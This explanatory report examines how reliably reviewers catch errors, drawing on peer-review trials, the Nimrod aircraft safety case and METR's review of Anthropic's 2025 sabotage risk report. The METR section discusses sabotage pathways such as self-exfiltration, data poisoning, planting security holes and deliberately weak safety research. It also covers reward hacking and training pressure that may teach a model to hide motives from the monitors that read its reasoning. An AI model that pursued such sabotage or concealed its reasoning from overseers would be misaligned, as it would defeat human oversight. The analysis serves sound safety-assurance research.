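| Removed | Signed | 1.7 |
| Removed | Unsigned | 2.1 |
| Shown | Signed | 1.8 |
| Shown | Unsigned | 1.9 |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. But seeing the names may have affected the verdict, because reviewers who saw them were more likely to recommend rejecting the paper, even though they had found no more problems in it.

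An earlier trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), had favoured blinding. Each of 127 manuscripts went to two reviewers, only one of whom saw the authors' names. The blinded reviews scored 3.5 for quality on a five-point scale, against 3.1 for the others. But Smith reports that three larger studies found no improvement. A later article by Godlee counts five trials of having reviewers sign their reviews. Four found no difference in quality and one found an improvement. More people seem to decline to review when they have to sign.

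Reviewers of a system card will inevitably know which company wrote it. Outside reviewers can choose whether to sign their findings, and readers may want to know who they are, but these trials give little reason to think that signing makes reviewers catch more errors.

### Training

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a larger trial at the BMJ. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published papers about ways of organising clinical work. They asked all 609 reviewers who agreed to take part to review the first paper. One group then attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a medical trial, another received the same material to study at home, and a third got no training. The second paper followed two or three months later, and the third about six months after that.

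*Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average, reviewers found 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors planted in it, or 29% to 33%. Nearly a quarter found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. In NASA's reading experiments, individual software developers found a similar share of the defects in general requirements documents, 21% to 32%.

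The table shows the average number of major errors that each group found after the training.

| Group | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 (24%) | 2.71 (30%) |
| Workshop | 2.96 (33%) | 3.18 (35%) |
| Home study | 3.14 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error in the second paper. In the third, the advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The gap narrowed because untrained reviewers found more errors than before, while trained reviewers did no worse. The third paper may have been easier, practice may have helped, or weaker reviewers may have dropped out. Reviewers who left after the first paper had found 2.11 of its major errors on average, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed.

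Training also changed reviewers' verdicts. Schroter and colleagues thought the papers were bad enough to reject. For the second paper, 92% of the home-study group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. Most untrained reviewers reached the right verdict even though they found, on average, only about two of the nine major errors. A correct verdict may be enough for a journal deciding whether to publish, but it is less useful to a company that plans to publish its system card anyway and wants a list of errors to correct.

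Other research on training is no more encouraging. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, although the results varied a lot.

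Choosing good reviewers may matter more than training them. *1997 Abstracts* (Peer Review Congress, 1997) includes a study of 2,220 reviews that editors had rated for quality. In that study, who wrote the review accounted for 41% of the variation in ratings that remained after allowing for differences between manuscripts and between editors. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of their work, and found that most background factors, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, did not predict the ratings. An organisation that needs reviewers for a system card would probably learn more from their past reviews than from their qualifications. However, both studies relied on editors' opinions, and a review that impresses an editor may still miss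 errors.

### Which errors reviewers notice

Schroter and colleagues describe the major errors that reviewers missed as methodological. Such errors often lead to faulty reasoning. In medicine, a common example is attributing better results to a treatment when the patients who received it may have been different from the start. The imaginary Heron card would contain a similar error if it attributed a drop in harmful answers to a new safeguard when the developer had also switched to easier test questions.

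Readers missed nearly all the presentation errors in a study by Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, though such errors ought to be easier to find. The researchers asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to search the tables and figures of a published heart study for discrepancies, meaning statements that could not both be true. The errors were real, not planted. The researchers knew of 37, and the readers found two more. On average, a reader found 4.7% of the 39, and 62% found none.

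Many of the errors needed no medical knowledge to spot:

- One table gave a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, in which each patient is 0.5%.
- A measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, but the table gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7.
- Patients who had already died or dropped out of contact later returned for check-ups.

The error that readers noticed most often was that the treated and untreated patients had differed in heart function before treatment began, but 82% of readers missed it. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart failure scale that has no negative values. Only 30% of readers said they had searched both main tables for discrepancies. Many had been thinking about what the results meant, which may be why readers were best at noticing an error directly relevant to the conclusion.

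A serious review would probably find more than 4.7% of the errors. Half of the readers were medical students, and the typical reader spent 20 minutes, while BMJ reviewers in the training trial spent nearly two hours on a paper. But even readers who had published research and spent at least 20 minutes found only 11.5% of the errors. Readers who spent longer found slightly more, but the researchers didn't assign the times, so the difference may be because keener readers chose to spend longer.

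Most readers would probably also miss the mismatch between the two virology scores in Heron's card. A company that wants to catch such mistakes should assign someone to recalculate the percentages and compare every number with the others it should match. That person won't always be able to explain a mismatch. The 18.1% in the heart study could be an arithmetic error, or the authors may have lacked data for some patients and forgotten to say so.

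Reviewers also miss most omissions. Peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in one group of medical trials, according to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*. But they do ask for missing information. Another study in the *1997 Abstracts* compared seven papers as submitted with the versions a journal published after review and editing. Of 206 substantive changes, 46% supplied missing information and only 7% corrected inaccuracies.

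A checklist may help reviewers catch omissions if they have to answer every question on it. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers used an online tool to check nine parts of each of 119 trial reports, and they detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual reviewers. But Cochrane found that emails asking reviewers to check a checklist's items probably made little or no difference to how complete the published papers were.

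A paper's conclusion can also affect how many errors reviewers find. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, describes a trial in which 210 reviewers each received one of two versions of the same paper. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and scored the identical methods higher in the positive one. It isn't obvious how this applies to a system card, because "We found no dangerous ability" is a negative result but also the one the developer's own reviewers would like to be true.

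### How far to trust these figures

Planted errors give a more reliable catch rate than inspection records do, because the researchers know how many errors the paper contains. Hundreds of reviewers also read the same paper, so differences in how many errors they find can't come from differences between papers.

The count still leaves out real flaws that were already in the paper. A reviewer who finds two of eight planted errors and three real flaws has found five problems but scores 25%. This matters less if the original paper was sound, and the papers in both BMJ trials had already passed peer review.

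The doctored papers were also poorer than those the BMJ would normally send to reviewers, as Schroter and colleagues acknowledge. Some reviewers searched for related work and found that the papers came from published articles. A few of these reviewers assumed that the papers must therefore be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with the papers and read them more closely.

The reviewers in the training trial were unpaid and knew they were in a study. They may have tried less hard because no real decision depended on their reports, or harder because they knew somebody was checking. Godlee and colleagues kept one group of reviewers unaware of their experiment and found no significant difference in how many weaknesses that group noticed. This suggests that knowing they are in a study doesn't change reviewers' results much.

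Reviewers may also stop listing errors once they have found enough to condemn a paper. Greenhalgh, an Oxford professor who reviewed the paper with eight errors, stopped after listing three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the journal wanted, but the journal never asked. Greenhalgh argues that many reviewers would have done the same, and that the BMJ wrongly treated review as spotting errors rather than as interpretation and judgement.

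Early stopping may explain some of the misses, but probably not most of them. A reviewer who stopped after three planted errors would still have beaten the average of two. Early stopping also doesn't explain the 16% who found none, unless they stopped at some other flaw. If it were the main cause, groups that rejected a paper more often should have listed fewer errors, but in the training trial, the groups that rejected the second paper most often also found the most errors in it. Cole and colleagues' readers only had to list discrepancies, not give a verdict, yet they missed far more. Anyone commissioning a review of a system card can reduce early stopping by asking the reviewer to keep going after the first serious flaw.

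Computer scientists have also used planted flaws, though not always to measure catch rates. In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) gave some reviewers a flawed paper and then a corrected version, to test whether they would stick too closely to their original scores. Other researchers have tested AI models with planted errors, and GPT-4 found 7 out of 13, according to *The role of large language models in the peer-review process*.

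Reviewers might report more errors if they were paid for each one. *Pandora's Box* (2024) describes a project called ERROR that pays people to check the code, statistics and references of influential psychology papers, with a bonus for any errors they find. Its founders took the idea from a 2010 economics paper that had influenced government budgets in Europe. The paper's mistakes came to light three years later, when a PhD student tried to reproduce the findings and the authors handed over their data.

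## The Nimrod aircraft safety case and its independent reviewer

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. In a safety case finished the year before, officials had rated the fire risk from one of the aircraft's hot-air ducts as tolerable. The Nimrod's independent adviser approved reports that it had not read.

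The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate, and published the results as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on the duct. Three design changes between about 1969 and 1989 created the danger. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* adds that quite possibly no part of the aircraft failed. If so, the hazard lay entirely in the design, where a safety case should find it. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the hazard and prevented the loss.

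### Who wrote the safety case and who approved it

BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, wrote the first two phases of the safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the work and carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of deviance*.

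BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", with work still to do, and 30% "unclassified", with no rating of the risk. Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the fire risk from the hot-air duct. For many open hazards, BAE Systems had written only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the other two organisations the impression that it had finished, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much was missing.

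The project team had the reports but did not read them carefully. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case without enough supervision. It signed off BAE Systems' work, then assessed the outstanding risks itself and labelled H73 "tolerable".

QinetiQ never clarified its role. It sent someone poorly briefed to the critical handover meeting, and its staff asked no intelligent questions there. It then signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. QinetiQ's technical assurance manager also failed to prevent this, though the manager's job was to stop QinetiQ from signing off anything it shouldn't, according to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*.

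A reader who didn't understand aircraft could still have noticed that the work was unfinished. Counting the listed hazards that had no risk rating would probably have revealed this in an afternoon.

### Mistakes that reading alone would not have exposed

Other defects were harder to find. The Military Aviation Authority describes several false statements in the safety case. The last column of the table lists what a reviewer would probably have needed to find each one.

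| Statement in the safety case | The facts | What a reviewer needed |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area where the fire later started. | The area had neither. | Design drawings or a look at the aircraft |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines were starting. | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning. | A conversation with the crew |
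| Insulation kept the outside of the ducts cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition. | An inspection of the aircraft |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006. | Maintenance records |

The safety case also omitted a serious danger. A valve just ahead of the compartment could release fuel during refuelling, and the fuel could run back along the fuselage and into the compartment. Crews had already seen fuel escape from the valve and re-enter the aircraft further back.

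People who flew and maintained Nimrods could have corrected much of this. But those at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, did not know the safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it. A conscientious reviewer at QinetiQ who had only the reports would have seen that the work was incomplete, but might well have believed the description of the fire suppression system.

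### Why everyone signed

Haddon-Cave found that all three organisations assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to document what they already believed. The flying record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because for much of that time the aircraft did not have its permanent refuelling equipment, and the RAF began using its Nimrods more heavily in the late 1990s. There were also warnings, such as the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished.

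Haste also contributed, as BAE Systems rushed its phases and cut corners even though the whole project lasted nearly four years. The ministry's logistics organisation was under pressure to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave blamed such pressures for distracting officials from safety. More time might have improved BAE Systems' analysis, but it would not have helped reviewers who never opened the reports.

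The review failed most directly because the reports went unread. Each organisation relied on another to do the work. In a speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave said people assumed they could relax once they had outsourced the safety case to the manufacturer. In the formula for combining reviewers, someone who doesn't read the document has a *p* of zero, so adding another such reviewer catches nothing more and can even do harm, because each signature reassures the next person.

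The role of commercial ties is harder to establish. BAE Systems was assessing an aircraft that it and its predecessors had designed and modified, and its customer was paying for a finished safety case. QinetiQ was supposed to check work managed by its own client, the project team. Both companies therefore had some reason to avoid raising problems. Haddon-Cave recommended changes to the relationships between the three organisations, and complained that safety cases in general tended to reach the conclusion that the customer or designer wanted.

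### The companies' replies

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]* quotes both companies' statements. BAE Systems said that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined." QinetiQ said it wanted time to study the report before answering in detail and would seek to learn from it.

BAE Systems' argument about the cause of the fire had some merit. Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it, and an earlier RAF inquiry had thought a leaking coupling as likely as an overflow. But the safety case understated the risk of leaks and missed the risk of overflow. It also left work on 40% of the hazards unfinished, which was a defect whatever caused the fire.

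The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in the *Nimrod Review* (2009), including one for a new independent airworthiness authority, Haddon-Cave noted in a statement that December.

### How much independence helped

QinetiQ met the usual definition of an independent reviewer for the first two phases because it was organisationally independent of BAE Systems. It did not meet that definition for the third phase, because the project team was both the author of that phase and QinetiQ's client. There is a similar question about METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report, given METR's contractual terms with the company.

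Independence leaves a reviewer free to report what they find, but it doesn't help if they haven't looked. Haddon-Cave's inquiry was in some ways less independent than QinetiQ was. According to the London Review of Books, it had no statutory powers, worked on Ministry of Defence premises and used some of the ministry's staff. Haddon-Cave still criticised the ministry severely and named the people he held responsible. But he had advantages, including two years for the inquiry and the knowledge that something had gone badly wrong.

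Haddon-Cave made independence one of four principles for military aviation safety, but he also wanted people inside organisations to challenge their colleagues. In the speech, he praised "Mr Awkward at the back of the room" and warned that agreement in a safety meeting can give false comfort. The review also quotes a former railway inspector's complaint that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

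The Nimrod case is extreme, and people know about it because it ended in disaster. Inquiries rarely investigate reviewers who caught a hazard in time, so the case can't show how often independent reviewers fail.

### Flawed arguments in three other safety cases

A small study of safety cases that had not led to accidents gives some idea of what people find when they do read them. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues report that two of them separately read three real safety cases and marked all the reasoning they considered faulty. Knight also worked on the experiment with 27 programs.

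One safety case covered a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically in European airspace. Another was for storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation, and the third was for managing Europe's air traffic as a single system.

| Safety case | Pages read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Different fallacies | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 9 | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
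| Waste storage | 22 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| European airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The waste storage total is lower than reviewer A's count because the two reviewers later agreed that one of A's three complaints was a false alarm.

The figures for vertical separation need adjusting, because 15 of the 29 fallacies were the same bad inference repeated. Reviewer B marked it every time, while reviewer A marked the first few and ignored the rest. If it is counted once, there were 15 different problems. Reviewer A found 12 of them and reviewer B found 4, with one in common. The capture–recapture formula would give an estimate of 12 × 4 / 1 = 48 problems, but a second match would have halved that to 24, so the estimate is almost useless.

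A typical fallacy in this safety case concerned the training of flight crews. The safety case cited four statements as direct evidence that the design of the training was valid, but only one was relevant. The other three reported that parts of the training had been specified, which doesn't show that the training would work. Heron's system card would contain the same fallacy if it cited the developer's written monitoring policy as evidence that the monitoring catches misuse.

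In the European airspace case, both reviewers noticed that the argument for the safety of the whole airspace rested on each region being safe. It did not cover the handover of aircraft from a controller in one region to a controller in the next.

Greenwell and colleagues suggest that reviewer A found more kinds of fallacy because that reviewer had more experience with logic. The reviewers disagreed even about simple matters of wording. In the vertical separation case, each marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, but they had no passage in common.

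The study was not designed to measure consistency, and two readers are too few to do so reliably. Both readers were study authors who expected to find fallacies, and they decided between themselves which complaints were valid. In the two air traffic cases, which were preliminary, they read only the argument diagrams, so some evidence that seemed missing may have been elsewhere in the document. Nobody knows how many fallacies both readers missed. Still, the results suggest that a single reader will overlook many reasoning errors that another would raise.

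Greenwell and colleagues later compiled a list of 33 fallacies, in eight groups, for reviewers without training in logic. They planned a controlled trial in which students and engineers would look for faulty arguments, some with the list and some without. Such a list would have been little help with the Nimrod's false statements. The argument that a fire suppression system reduces the danger of fire is logical, but the Nimrod's system did not exist. The list also leaves out wishful thinking, because Greenwell and colleagues thought people were very unlikely to put it explicitly in a safety argument. The belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway did harm even though it was not part of the written argument.

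### Confirmation bias and the reply from defenders

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with Knight, considers it a basic weakness of safety cases, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is. A regulator who reads only that argument may come to share the engineer's view of the system instead of challenging it.

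Leveson prefers rules that require companies to follow a specified process. In *NYTimes*, an email thread among safety engineers about a newspaper article, Leveson (2014) argued that such a process isn't subject to confirmation bias because the company doesn't choose which information to give the regulator. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

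Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, disagreed. In the same *NYTimes* thread, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who assess civil aircraft don't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. In a follow-up thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin added that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment to both kinds of assessor, and reported seeing no systematic bias in those who work with safety cases. This is weak evidence that the bias is rare, because it is one expert's experience of assessors they respect.

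Part of the dispute was over the term "confirmation bias". In another message in that thread, Ladkin allowed that safety cases might make people more likely to conclude wrongly that a system is safe, at least in the American oil industry, but he objected to using that term for the reason. White, who had written several safety cases, accepted in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) that authors set out to argue that a system is safe, but questioned whether that is bias.

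A later defence, *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020), concedes more. It comes from the University of York, where researchers developed much of the theory behind safety cases. It rejects some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. That criticism did apply to the Nimrod, whose safety case came some three decades after the aircraft entered service. But Habli and colleagues call the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection, and say there is only poor evidence that safety cases are worth their cost. They add that the same question is unsettled for most other safety activities, which presumably include the prescribed processes that Leveson prefers.

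The Nimrod case supports Leveson's account of authors better than her account of reviewers. The organisations that produced the safety case started from the belief that the aircraft was safe. QinetiQ's staff, however, hadn't read the safety case, so its one-sided argument couldn't have persuaded them. At most, the same belief may explain why they saw no need to read it. A prescribed process might not have saved the aircraft, since the project team failed to follow its own safety management plan and QinetiQ's sign-off broke the relevant regulations and standards.

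Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change their purpose. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and having the ministry write them itself, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The writers would ask what could make an aircraft unsafe, rather than set out to show that it was safe.

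## METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report

In 2025 the testing nonprofit METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that two of its models were very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe. METR read confidential drafts, questioned Anthropic for weeks and published its disagreements. It took far more care than QinetiQ, which signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also describes each step of the review, so readers can trace one important discovery to the question that led to it.

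### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic (2025) examined what it called sabotage risk, the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, does something that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report is mainly about Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, but also covers the slightly newer Opus 4.1. Its first author, Bowman (2025), said in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the report ran to about 60 pages and took about six months. Most of the last several months was spent asking people at the company who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell and how fast anyone would respond.

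Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability, because the authors did not think they understood the dangers well enough to agree on one. The argument starts from three general claims:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
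3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic did not think these claims were enough on their own, so it also examined nine pathways by which sabotage could set up a catastrophe. For each, it judged how often the model would have to misbehave, how complex the misbehaviour would be, and how much reassurance various safeguards gave. The table shows its ratings for the two factors that apply to every pathway.

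| Pathway | Misbehaviour required | Reassurance from lack of motive | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety projects | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting security holes for later models to use | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Fairly frequent, fairly complex | Strong | Moderate |
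| Leaking Anthropic's secrets | Rare, simple | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself out of the company and running independently | Rare, complex | Moderate | Strong |
| Running secretly inside the company | Fairly frequent, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | Frequent, fairly complex | Strong | Moderate |

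Anthropic considered leaks the pathway it was least able to rule out, but also the furthest removed from an actual catastrophe.

According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's policy required an argument of this kind only for models more capable than any it had yet built, and one aim of this practice exercise was to try out a process for internal and external review. Both models were already on sale, so even a damning review could not have delayed their release, and Anthropic had less to lose from candour than it would have had just before a launch.

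### The review from August to October

A few METR employees had commented informally on early drafts. The official review began on August 20, when Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft, along with its planned redactions and the replacement text. They communicated through a shared Slack channel. Anthropic soon shared a draft of a parallel review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, and let METR talk to Apollo Research, another testing organisation, about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4. METR also received sample data from the tests behind the model's system card.

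METR then asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist. Unlike an inspection checklist, it is for the developer to answer. It sets out the assumptions that the reviewer's conclusions will depend on, and the developer has to say whether it can confirm each one and briefly explain why. METR had introduced it that summer in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. The assumptions for Anthropic included these:

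- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its performance on the abilities under assessment.
- The model had no surprising features, unknown to METR, that would make it substantially more capable.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests, at any point in training.
- Nobody had directly penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning.
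- Anthropic was not withholding any other information that researchers would consider essential.

METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, which would give anyone who knew better a chance to object. It also asked follow-up questions in five areas:

1. How had Anthropic checked the accuracy of its automated monitors? Anthropic sent evidence. METR considered testing the monitors on its own collection of misbehaving models' transcripts, but the misbehaviour was too different from what the monitors looked for.
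2. What had happened with a "deceptive AI" persona that early versions of the model sometimes adopted? Anthropic sent evidence on this too.
3. How had Anthropic calculated the increase in effective compute between models, a measure of training scale that takes better methods into account? Anthropic explained its method in stages, but METR could not directly verify the estimates.
4. How much had training discouraged the model from writing down certain kinds of reasoning? Anthropic's answer to this one changed.
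5. Had any employee blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on? Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of violations related to sabotage risk.

METR wanted to test the checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published its review, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. This interview only weakly confirms the answers, because one employee is unlikely to know about everything from the training rewards to the security monitors.

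METR also assessed the redactions, which readers of the public version could not do. It found them fairly small, clearly marked and justified by the need to prevent misuse or protect commercial secrets. The only redactions that mattered to its conclusions were estimates of the increase in effective compute and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of what it had withheld.

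Both documents went through several revisions. METR's published review, dated October 28, assesses the version of the report it received on October 26.

### Twenty-three issues, then twelve

METR rated 16 claims in the report. It agreed with 14 and "mostly" agreed with the other two, the general claims about hiding reasoning and about dangerous goals. It raised nine minor issues, which were very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, and three significant issues, each of which made a claim meaningfully less certain but didn't change the conclusion. It raised no critical issues, meaning ones likely to affect the conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones.

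The fall from 23 issues to 12 gives some indication of how much the report improved, but it doesn't measure how well the review detected problems. Some of the 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original issues no longer appeared. METR says the published report addressed many of these, but METR may also have dropped or merged some. It raised further points in conversation and other messages, so neither list is complete.

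Nobody knows how many defects METR missed, either. Capture–recapture can't estimate the number from the overlap between METR's list and the internal team's, because METR had read a draft of the internal review. Any overlap might only mean that METR agreed with points it had already seen.

Some issues may also be false alarms. Many are disagreements about how much weight a piece of evidence deserves, which are harder to check than a line of code. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the two reviews but did not endorse every concern in them.

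The table sorts the 12 published issues into the four classes of defect.

| Class | Significant | Minor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation error | 0 | 0 | None |
| Reasoning error | 2 | 5 | The report treats the ease of tricking Opus 4 into breaking its rules as evidence that it can't carry out complex plans. |
| Omission | 1 | 4 | The report doesn't explain how Anthropic judged the difficulty of poisoning training data. |
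| Source error | 0 | 0 | None |

Some of these classifications are debatable. METR labelled ten issues as problems of analytical rigour and two as missing information. The table counts three of the ten as omissions because METR mainly objected that the report left something out, such as how complex a task had to be before Claim 2 applied to it.

The two significant reasoning errors are closely related. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not keep a deceptive motive hidden across many tests, because it would have to devise a strategy without ever writing out its reasoning. METR replied that hiding a motive might not take explicit reasoning, because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, could have made concealment a habit. METR made the same objection to Anthropic's confidence in its alignment tests. A model might learn to recognise a test without reasoning about it,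 and Claim 2 covered only complex tasks. METR still thought serious hidden misbehaviour was unlikely, because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

One of the minor issues concerns a kind of planted-error trial, in which Anthropic trained models to have a hidden flaw and asked auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded, and Anthropic took this as some evidence that its audit of Opus 4 would have caught dangerous goals. METR was not surprised by their success, because the planted flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger. It wanted to know whether auditors would also catch rare or sophisticated flaws.

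Another minor issue concerns reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn its reward without doing the task properly. Anthropic had penalised the hacks it caught, and it wanted to know whether Opus 4 had stopped cheating or had only learned to conceal it. It compared how often an automated classifier flagged cheating when given full transcripts and when given only the model's reasoning and comments. Anthropic expected the second rate to fall faster if the model were learning concealment, but the two rates fell together. METR objected that it wasn't obvious how the rates should compare if the model were learning to hide its cheating, so the result was weaker evidence than Anthropic suggested.

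The count of zero presentation errors doesn't mean that the report had none. METR was assessing an argument rather than proofreading, and it may have sent small corrections privately. The count of zero source errors is more misleading, because the most important problem the review found was a source error that Anthropic corrected before publication.

### The answer that changed

Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic's argument relied heavily on this text. Automated monitors checked it for signs of sabotage, and Anthropic doubted that the model could carry out a complicated deception without mentioning it in its reasoning. But training can make the reasoning less revealing. If a developer penalises a model whenever it writes about cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without writing about it.

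In its first answers to the checklist, Anthropic indicated that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. METR asked for details, and when Anthropic investigated, it found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic then revised several sections of the report.

In the published version, Anthropic acknowledges "some optimization pressure" that probably discouraged Opus 4 and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. It adds that METR's questions were the only reason internal miscommunications on the subject became clear. Anthropic had moved away from this kind of training for its newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and says that working with METR sped up some changes in its practices. It gave METR more details privately and later published some information in the Haiku 4.5 system card.

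Nobody could have found this error by rereading the draft, because the authors were mistaken about the training. METR could not have found it alone either, as it doesn't list training code or logs among the materials it received. Anthropic's staff could have checked, but apparently nobody did until METR raised the question and people with access to the records answered it. Even the Alignment Stress-Testing team had not cleared up the confusion, although Bowman says it had access to all the same information as the authors and checked the report's facts.

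The episode also shows the risk of relying on checklists alone. Anthropic seems to have given its first answer in good faith, but METR would have relied on a doubtful assurance if it had accepted the completed form without further questions. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers had increased METR's confidence in the results of its GPT-5 evaluation. Such answers deserve less weight when nobody has followed them up. METR pressed Anthropic on only some of its answers, and the others may also have contained mistakes.

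The correction did not change anyone's view of the overall risk, but it strengthened METR's objection to Claim 2, because a model under this kind of pressure is more likely to learn to leave harmful motives out of its reasoning. One error found this way can't show how reliably follow-up questions expose training errors. Anthropic later found errors of the same kind in later models.

### How independent METR was

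METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But Anthropic and other developers give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also relies on for its research and engineering. METR therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with these companies.

METR also had to submit its review to Anthropic before releasing it, because the two organisations had signed a nondisclosure agreement. METR understood that Anthropic would check only for confidential information, not judge the conclusions, but this understanding was informal. Anthropic changed nothing, and METR reports that the process did not affect the review's conclusions or tone. Even so, this requirement meant that METR lacked full organisational independence.

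METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, so the arrangement was not tested by a disagreement over it. METR (2026) provides some evidence that METR would have published an unfavorable verdict, since it later found that part of another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Confidentiality limits outside scrutiny even when a company behaves well. Anthropic's answers to the assurance checklist remain private, so outsiders can't look for mistakes in them. METR had made a similar concession in its GPT-5 report. METR's Lucas Sato said on LessWrong that METR removed details of the checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning after OpenAI reviewed the report, and that none of the removals affected the conclusions.

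### Proposals for stronger audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Higher levels require more time and access, and rely less on the company's own claims.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, some confidential information, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
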